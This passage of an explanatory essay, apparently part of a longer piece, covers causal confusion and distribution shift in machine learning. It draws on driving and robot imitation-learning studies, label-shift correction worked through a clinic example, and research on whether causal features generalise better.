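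Policies can be tried out only where a crash does no harm, and an expert may not be available to answer questions. Both methods also need input features that separate causes from consequences. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three inputs together, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial episodes and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. They tested the methods only on simple artificial tasks.

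### Driving models in 2025 and 2026

Masking the dashboard is not enough in practice. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that imitators can work out past actions from a sequence of images. Many driving models also receive the car's speed, and speed is a consequence of earlier braking. The paper treats "copycat", "inertia" and "causal confusion" as names for the same problem.

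*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) reported a failure very like the one in the 8% calculation. Alpamayo-1.5, the model it studied, writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. A simple classifier could tell from the model's internal representation of the pictures whether a stationary obstacle was ahead, with an AUROC of 0.998. Yet 58% of the planned paths ran into the obstacle. In unusual traffic situations, removing the record of the car's own motion changed the planned forward movement about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras did.

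The model's written reasoning had little effect either. Turning a stopped vehicle sideways raised the share of written explanations that called for a stop from 10% to 99%, but changed the planned distance by only 0.41 meters.

The researchers then put the model in control in simulated scenes where a car ahead had stopped and only braking could prevent a collision. The model slowed a little but hit the car in 13 of 24 scenes. When they guided its planning with the exact position of the obstacle, without retraining, it hit none, so it was able to brake. They did not investigate how training had produced the fault. The fault would hardly have shown up in recorded drives, because human drivers rarely approach a stationary obstacle in their lane at speed.

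Some tests give the model the equivalent of the brake light. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, starts from a moment in a human's drive and scores a model's plan for the next four seconds. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a planner's camera input with stored information from earlier drives at the same place, so it could not see the current traffic. It still scored 91.1, against 93.7 with cameras. In most of the stops they examined at red lights and crosswalks, the car's initial motion already contained a braking signal. The same substitution reduced performance much more on Bench2Drive, where the model controls the car over longer routes.

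A car's angle, like its speed, can mislead a model. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes a planner facing an obstacle while oncoming traffic blocks the way around it. When the researchers rotated the car by about 10 to 15 degrees, the planner's target speed jumped to normal driving speed. In the training drives, a car at that angle had probably begun to overtake, which a competent driver does only when the way is clear.

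Such shortcuts help less when the data is more varied. A planner that used only the car's past motion had done well on nuScenes, an older collection of mostly straightforward driving. On the broader *DriveE2E* (2025), it did worst both when scored against recordings and when it controlled the car.

Another approach is to change the network. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that plans one path from the scene and another mainly from the car's motion, then combines them. This keeps the motion data, which a driver needs because stopping distance depends on speed.

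Data on the car's own motion can be helpful if the model is trained while it is in control. In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) let a small network drive in a simulator and rewarded it for staying close to the human's recorded path and speed. It scored 86.5 on a benchmark with reacting traffic, while the same network trained by behavioral cloning scored 32.4. Copying doesn't account for the whole gap, since a model trained only on recordings also gets little practice at recovering from small mistakes. But the motion data improved the network trained in control and made planners trained on recordings worse.

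### Robots that repeat themselves

A robot arm's joint positions are consequences of its earlier movements, and a policy can use them to repeat a path from training. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) compared policies with and without this input. Removing the joint positions raised the average success rate from 0% to 85% when the height of the task changed, and from 6% to 64% when its horizontal position changed. The policies without them relied on wide-angle cameras whose view covered everything the task required.

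Only some kinds of policy copy too much. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a robot's previous action predicted its next one. Policies trained by regression were more predictable than the human demonstrators, while diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from random ones, were far less predictable. Training the diffusion policies to predict past actions as well as future ones improved them, although this is the opposite of the usual cure for copying.

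Diffusion policies can still replay demonstrations. *BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on four real-world tasks that required memory. The average success rate was 12.8% for policies that received a history of images and 14.4% for those that saw only the current one. In a task that involved moving marshmallows, the robot sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper. *BPP* attributes the failures to demonstrations that contain only a few of the histories a robot can produce through its own mistakes. Giving the policy only a few key moments from the past raised the average success rate to 53.6%.

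In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. They trained nearly 200 policies and found that long histories often work well with a suitable network and enough demonstrations. Their robot did well on a version of the marshmallow task after 100 demonstrations, although differences in the robot and its surroundings may have helped. They add that nobody has rigorously established how far causal confusion applies to diffusion policies.

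Researchers disagree about whether to call the problem causal confusion or a distribution shift caused by feedback. Both descriptions are correct for the brake light. The model learns to rely on the light because the recordings contain only one frame per stop in which a pedestrian is ahead and the light is off. When the model drives, it produces many such frames.

In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (November 2026) described a related problem that more data does not fix. A small network learns to correct a robot's main model, and its target is the human operator's action minus the main model's action. The main model's action is an ingredient of this target, not a consequence of it. If the small network receives that action as an input, it can learn to cancel it, and then has to learn the operator's whole action from a few examples. The researchers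 proved that learning the correction with this input is equivalent to learning the whole action, however much data there is. They withheld the input, and two hours of human data raised the robot's success at inserting a plug into a socket from 10% to 53%.

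## When consequences of the target are worth keeping

A model that uses an estate agent's fee becomes unreliable when agencies change their rates, as does one that uses a chest drain when doctors change their practice. Other consequences of a target come from processes that hardly change, such as the effect of a disease on the body. A model that uses one of these can still give wrong probabilities when the disease becomes rarer or more common, but a simple adjustment corrects these probabilities.

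### A symptom after an epidemic

Suppose that a symptom appears in 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. A clinic trains a model on records from an epidemic, when half its patients were ill. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a patient with the symptom is ill:

(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.90

After the epidemic only 5% of patients are ill, and the same calculation gives a much lower figure:

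(0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.045 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 0.32

| Out of 10,000 patients | During the epidemic | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, with the symptom | 4,500 | 450 |
| Healthy, with the symptom | 500 | 950 |
| Ill, without the symptom | 500 | 50 |
| Healthy, without the symptom | 4,500 | 8,550 |
| Share ill among those with the symptom | 90% | 32% |
| Share ill among those without it | 10% | 0.6% |

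The disease still causes the symptom in nine out of ten ill patients. The probability of disease given the symptom falls because healthy patients now outnumber ill ones by 19 to 1, so most people with the symptom are healthy. A model with the old predictions of 90% and 10% would overestimate the share of patients who are ill, putting it at 21%, about four times the true share.

The remedy is the correction that Kina and Petersen applied separately to patients with and without a drain. Before anyone checks for the symptom, the odds of illness are 1 to 1 during the epidemic and 1 to 19 after it. The symptom multiplies these odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9 in both periods. Dividing the old model's odds by 19 changes them from 9 to 1 to 9 to 19 for patients with the symptom, a probability of 32%, and from 1 to 9 to 1 to 171 for patients without it, or 0.6%. These are the true probabilities, so retraining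 on new patients could not improve on them.

After the epidemic, the old predictions have an average squared error of 0.090. Predicting 5% for everyone would give 0.048, so someone who knows the new rate would predict better by ignoring the symptom than by using the uncorrected model. The corrected model's error is 0.036. The AUROC (counting ties as half) is 0.90 in all of these periods and versions, because it depends only on how often the symptom appears in ill and in healthy patients. A developer who watched only the AUROC would not notice that the probabilities were wrong.

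### Estimating the new rate without new diagnoses

The correction requires the new rate of illness, which a clinic may not know. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, showed how to estimate it from patients whom nobody has diagnosed yet. If π is the unknown rate, then

share of patients with the symptom = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π)

After the epidemic 14% of patients have the symptom, so π = (0.14 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.05.

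Any classifier can take the place of the symptom. The developer uses labelled data to build a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier predicts each label for each true label. Under label shift, the chance of each prediction for a given true label is the same in the new data. The developer can then use the frequencies of the classifier's predictions on new cases to write one linear equation per label, and solve these equations for the new label frequencies.

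The method works even if the classifier is inaccurate or badly calibrated. It requires only that every label in the new data also occurs in the training data, and that the confusion matrix is invertible. With two labels, the second condition means that the classifier flags ill and healthy patients at different rates.

However, a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 new patients, the estimate of 5% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. If the symptom appeared in 55% of ill patients and 45% of healthy ones, the standard error would be about 16 points, too large for the estimate to be useful. Lipton and colleagues proved a general bound on the error, which shrinks as either data set grows and increases as the confusion matrix gets closer to non-invertible.

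The share of patients a model flags can be above or below the true rate. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5%, and they suspect the true rate is even higher. Suppose the model catches 60% of cases and wrongly flags 0.04% of healthy patients. It would then flag 0.1% of patients in August. The true rate in January would be about 8.3%, because the model misses many cases and raises few false alarms. In the symptom example, false alarms are common, and the true rate of 5% is well below the 14% of patients who have the symptom.

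### When the mechanism is not the same

The method attributes every change in the features to a change in the target. Suppose 5% of patients are still ill, but pollen now gives 20% of healthy people the symptom. The share of patients with the symptom rises to 23.5%, and the formula gives an illness rate of about 17%.

The same mistake with the agent's fee would be just as serious. If agents cut their rate from 5.5% to 4.5%, the average fee falls by 18%. A developer who assumed label shift would conclude that house prices had fallen by 18% and wrongly adjust the model for lower prices, when only its fee rate was out of date. The developer can't tell from unlabelled records whether prices or the fee rate changed.

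They also can't show which way the causation runs. If the feature were a cause of the disease, such as exposure to a toxin, it would be natural to hold the probability of illness given exposure constant. A change in the distribution of the features alone is called covariate shift. A fall in exposure from 50% to 14% would then mean that 21% of people are now ill, whereas under label shift the same data imply 5%.

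In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) give the general reason for treating the two directions differently. They assume that the mechanism from cause to effect contains no information about how common each value of the cause is, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. Since a prediction from effect to cause depends on both, they recommend first estimating the mechanism (how often each feature value occurs for each value of the target) and then applying Bayes' theorem.

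Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, say that most machine learning tasks infer causes from effects. One of their examples is handwriting. A person's intention to write a 7 produces the image, so a program that reads digits works from effect to cause. Excluding every consequence of the target would leave such tasks with almost no features, as with chest X-rays.

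Schölkopf and colleagues present their argument as an insight and prove no theorems. The assumption is most plausible for natural processes. It can fail in a clinic if a screening campaign brings in people with milder illness, because that would change both the rate of illness and the share of ill patients who have the symptom.

### Separating the disease from what goes with it

Consequences of a disease often appear in the same data as features that merely tend to accompany it. Researchers have proved conditions under which a model can use the consequences without relying on the accompanying features. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, by Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), considers predicting the star rating of a film review from its text. The reviewer's opinion and the film's genre both affect the words. Genre may also correlate with rating in the training data,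 for example because fans of romantic comedies rate more generously than fans of horror.

The paper calls a model counterfactually invariant if its prediction would stay the same had the genre been different and everything else equal. Nobody can observe the alternative review, but we can test one consequence of the definition with ordinary data. When the target causes the features, an invariant model's scores for reviews with the same rating must have the same distribution in every genre. For example, its scores for three-star reviews should be distributed the same way for comedies and horror films.

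Veitch and colleagues then proved that the invariant model with the lowest training error is also the best invariant model in any new setting where only the correlation between genre and rating changes, while the causal diagram and the mix of ratings stay the same. If genre is purely a distraction, this model also has the lowest worst-case error over all such settings, provided no genre always goes with a single rating. If the words affected by both genre and opinion carry useful information, an invariant model has to discard some of it and may do worse than necessary.

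Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, proved a related result without using imaginary reviews. Their example is a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays and could use the patient's sex as a shortcut. Suppose the model's scores have the same distribution for men and women among patients with pneumonia, and also among patients without it. Its average error then stays the same even if the proportions of men and women among ill and healthy patients change, as long as the overall rate of pneumonia doesn't.

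A numerical example shows how the proof works, with a drain in place of sex. Suppose a model's average error on ill patients is 0.1 with a drain and 0.5 without. If 75% of ill patients have drains, the overall average is 0.20. If more cautious treatment lowers that share to 30%, the average rises to 0.38. A model with an error of 0.25 in both groups would average 0.25 under either practice. In Makar and D'Amour's diagram, sex and pneumonia don't affect each other, whereas a collapsed lung leads to a drain. The proof still holds because it uses only the error in each group and the size of the groups.

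They also proved that the best model with this stability predicts from the part of the image that the disease itself affects. For a collapsed lung, that would be the lung edge, not the drain.

To test the theory, Makar and D'Amour selected X-rays so that 90% of patients with pneumonia were women and 90% of healthy patients were men. An ordinary network had the best AUROC on similar test data, but it got worse quickly as they weakened and then reversed the correlation. Networks with a penalty on differences between the sexes were more stable. A penalty that ignored the diagnosis pushed men and women as whole groups towards the same scores, which removed too much information.

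Veitch and colleagues also found that the right penalty depends on the causal direction. They added a meaningless marker to common words in clothing reviews and made it correlate with the rating. Changing the marker altered the predicted rating in as few as 1.4% of reviews when the penalty compared reviews with the same rating, but in at least 2.8% when the penalty ignored the rating, and reaching 2.8% made the model less accurate. In another test, on real product reviews whose text was a consequence of the target, the penalty for the wrong causal direction made the model more sensitive to the feature it should have ignored.

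Both sets of proofs assume that the target's frequencies stay fixed while other correlations change. The label shift correction assumes the opposite, so a hospital that faces both changes would need both remedies.

Neither remedy helps much with the fee. If a model's predictions must stay the same when only the agent's rate changes, the model has to ignore the fee, because the whole fee changes with the rate. The exception is when the records include the rate, since the model can then divide the fee by it.

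### Sixteen tasks with real shifts

Theory does not settle how often a target's causes are the safer features to use in practice. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they trained models on data from one or more environments and tested them on data from a new one.

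They sorted the features by reading research in each field and consulting government sources and a medical practitioner. A feature counted as causal if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. The larger "arguably causal" set added features that plausibly affect the target, even if the target may also affect them. A feature counted as a consequence if the target almost certainly affects it and it is hard to argue that the feature affects the target.

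For diabetes, the causal features were education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity, diet and exercise were arguably causal. They affect the risk of diabetes, but a diagnosis may also change how people live. The consequences included high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease and stroke.

| Task | Training environments | New environment | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Consequences |
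|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stamps | Eight US regions | East South Central | 28 | 25 | 12 | None |
| Income | Eight US regions | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Public health cover | No disability | Disability | 19 | 16 | 8 | None |
| Unemployment | High school diploma or more | No diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | Rest of the US | South | 54 | 36 | 8 | None |
| Diabetes | White | Other races | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
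| Hypertension | Normal weight or under | Overweight or obese | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| College completion | Some types of college | Other types | 118 | 34 | 11 | None |
| Correct answers in online lessons | About 700 schools | 10 other schools | 15 | 13 | 9 | None |
| Length of intensive care | Other insurance | Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | None |
| Death in hospital | Other insurance | Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | None |
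| Hospital readmission | Other admissions | Emergency room | 46 | 42 | 5 | None |
| Lead in children's blood | Higher incomes | Near or below the poverty line | 7 | 6 | 5 | None |
| Sepsis | Up to 47 hours in intensive care | More than 47 hours | 40 | 39 | 5 | None |
| Use of health care | Public insurance | Private insurance only | 218 | 129 | 20 | None |
| Poverty | US citizens | Non-citizens | 54 | 43 | 15 | 6 |

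In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the best accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the training and the new environments. Models that used the arguably causal features did at least as well as models that used only the causal ones, again within the margin of error.

Using only causal features did not reduce the loss of accuracy in the move either. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less with all features than with the causal ones. The causal features did better only in predicting deaths in hospital, where the models predicted the more common outcome for everyone. In 15 tasks, the drops with all features and with the arguably causal ones were indistinguishable.

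Accuracy differed between feature sets much more on some tasks than on others. In Nastl and Hardt's charts, accuracies in the new environment span roughly 20 percentage points for income. For diabetes, they span little more than one point, even counting a model that predicts the same outcome for everyone.

In seven of the 16 tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the most common label, so the comparison is between a useful model and one that is barely useful. Their weak performance is unsurprising in the two intensive care tasks, where the causal set had 5 of the 7,491 features. The arguably causal sets give a fairer comparison, but they include features that are partly consequences, so they can't show how well the causes alone would do.

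### What the consequences contributed

Nastl and Hardt identified clear consequences of the target in five tasks. For unemployment, these were weeks worked in the past year, usual hours per week and whether the person had worked in the past week. For income, they were two kinds of health insurance and whether the person was looking for work.

Models using only the consequences predicted no better in the training environments than giving everyone the same answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Yet adding the consequences to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks, a result Nastl and Hardt call "astounding".

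The symptom example suggests how this can happen. Accuracy changes only when the best guess changes. When 5% of people are ill, the symptom raises the probability of illness to only 32%, so the best guess is still healthy. Suppose that a tenth of the population has a risk factor that raises the rate of illness to 20%. This doesn't change the best guess either. But for a person with both the symptom and the risk factor, the odds of illness are 1/4 × 9 = 9/4, or a probability of 69%, so the best guess becomes ill. Neither feature alone beats the 95% accuracy of calling everyone healthy, but together they reach 96%.

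The five tasks probably understate how many features were consequences of the target. In the hospital mortality task, Nastl and Hardt put vital signs in the arguably causal set because doctors use them to choose treatments, but they acknowledge that vital signs also reflect the patient's health. If a patient is already dying, abnormal vital signs are partly a result of that.

Algorithms that search for causes in the data didn't sort the features any better. Invariant causal prediction could run on six of the tasks and found causes in only one, unemployment. One of the two features it selected was whether the person had worked in the past week, which is a consequence of the target. For diabetes, two other algorithms selected high blood pressure, which is also a consequence, according to Nastl and Hardt.

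### Why the causes did worse

The shifts in these tasks may have been too mild for worst-case guarantees to matter. Nastl and Hardt checked this with artificial data, in which they could shift each variable separately by up to ten times the standard deviation of its noise. Using all the features gave the best accuracy except when only the consequences of the target shifted. Even then, using the causes alone was more accurate only after a large shift.

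The real environments differed considerably in some ways. The share of people with the more common label fell by 7.7 percentage points in the income task and 21.6 points in the poverty task. But these figures measure changes in the target, not in the mechanisms behind its consequences.

Missing causes are another likely reason. A rule based on the causes is sure to remain valid only if the records contain all of them. Suppose a model that predicts a 5% risk of disease from age and sex is used in a town where polluted water has made half the people ill. If the records don't mention the water, the model still predicts about 5%. A model that uses the symptom predicts an average of 16% even without correction, because the pollution has made the symptom more common, and the label shift correction would bring the average to 50%.

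Features that are neither causes nor consequences can also stand in for missing causes. Nastl and Hardt removed features one at a time and found that accuracy in the new environment fell noticeably without marital status in the income task, state of residence in the hypertension task, and the hospital in the sepsis task. They suggest that these features carry information about people's economic circumstances or about the kinds of patients a hospital treats.

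A cause's effect can vary from place to place. Nastl and Hardt note that smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but much less so in California. An extra room also adds more to a house's price in some cities than in others. In the online lessons task, models even predicted better in new schools without one of the causes, the feature that records which skill a question tests. This may be because the mix of skills differed greatly between schools.

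Mistakes in sorting the features are a less convincing explanation. Nastl and Hardt repeated the tests with single features removed from the causal set or added to the arguably causal one. They also tried 500 random sets of features in each of 14 tasks. Apart from a few sets in the online lessons task, none did significantly better than using all the features. A random search can miss a good set among millions, but a few misplaced features could hardly have produced the overall result.

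Nastl and Hardt also suggest a theoretical reason. They argue that if every environment contains the same kinds of cases in different proportions, the most accurate classifier in one is also the most accurate in the others. This is true if the features determine the target exactly, or if the change in proportions depends only on the features, but it can fail otherwise. The clinic has the same four kinds of patients during and after the epidemic, yet the best guess for a patient with the symptom changes from ill to healthy.

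### How far this applies to a fee

The study is good evidence against always deleting consequences of the target, but weak evidence that a feature like the agent's fee is safe, because the consequences it tested predicted little by themselves. They were like the noisiest fee in the worked example, not a nearly exact one. A change in the rate is also the only kind of shift for which causes did better in Nastl and Hardt's artificial data.

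The tasks also can't show whether a feature would be available in time. People answering an employment survey report their current job status and last week's work together. Their answer about last week's work may help fill in a missing status, but an agency forecasting who will lose a job next year doesn't have that year's answers yet.

Nastl and Hardt point to a case closer to the fee. Other researchers trained models on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. In 2008 the hospital changed its information system, which changed how staff recorded measurements, and the models' performance dropped significantly. Performance stayed much steadier when the researchers had grouped the raw entries into clinical concepts, so that different records of the same bodily quantity counted as one feature. The new system changed only how the hospital recorded patients' bodies,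 so the grouping kept the stable part of the mechanism, much as dividing each fee by its own rate would.

### Choosing with a few new cases

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, argue that invariant methods have done poorly against ordinary training because stable features usually can't be identified from the training data and may predict poorly in the new setting.

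Their example is predicting skin cancer in a new population. The developer knows the causes of the disease, and knows that one symptom looks different in this population because skin tones differ. A second symptom may or may not have changed. The developer can use the causes alone or add the second symptom, which would improve the predictions if it hasn't changed. The training data can't show whether it has, but data from a few diagnosed patients in the new population might.

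For linear models, Kostin and colleagues worked out how many labelled cases this choice requires. With plenty of training data and some limits on how far the features shift, the number is roughly inversely proportional to the difference in average squared error between the candidate models, and it grows slowly with the number of candidates. They proved that no method can reliably do much better. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new cases may require a number inversely proportional to the square of that difference.

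A developer therefore needs fewer new sales to choose the right model when the shift is large. At a fee rate of 1.5%, the old house price model has a typical error of 271, compared with 60 for a model that uses only size and location. At 4.5%, the errors are 70 and 60. The difference in squared error is about 50 times as large at 1.5%, so by this rule a developer would need about 50 times as many new sales to choose correctly at 4.5%.

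A developer who knows how the fee arises can correct the model, which works better than choosing between the two. If the new rate is 4.5%, one completed sale at 400 gives the rate to within about 0.25 percentage points, and the average from ten such sales is accurate to about 0.08 points. Refitting the model with that average gives a typical error of about 22, nearly as low as the 21 of a model retrained on many sales at the new rate. The valuation service needs a few sales with known prices to make this correction, whereas the clinic needed no new diagnoses because the mechanism producing the symptom had not changed.
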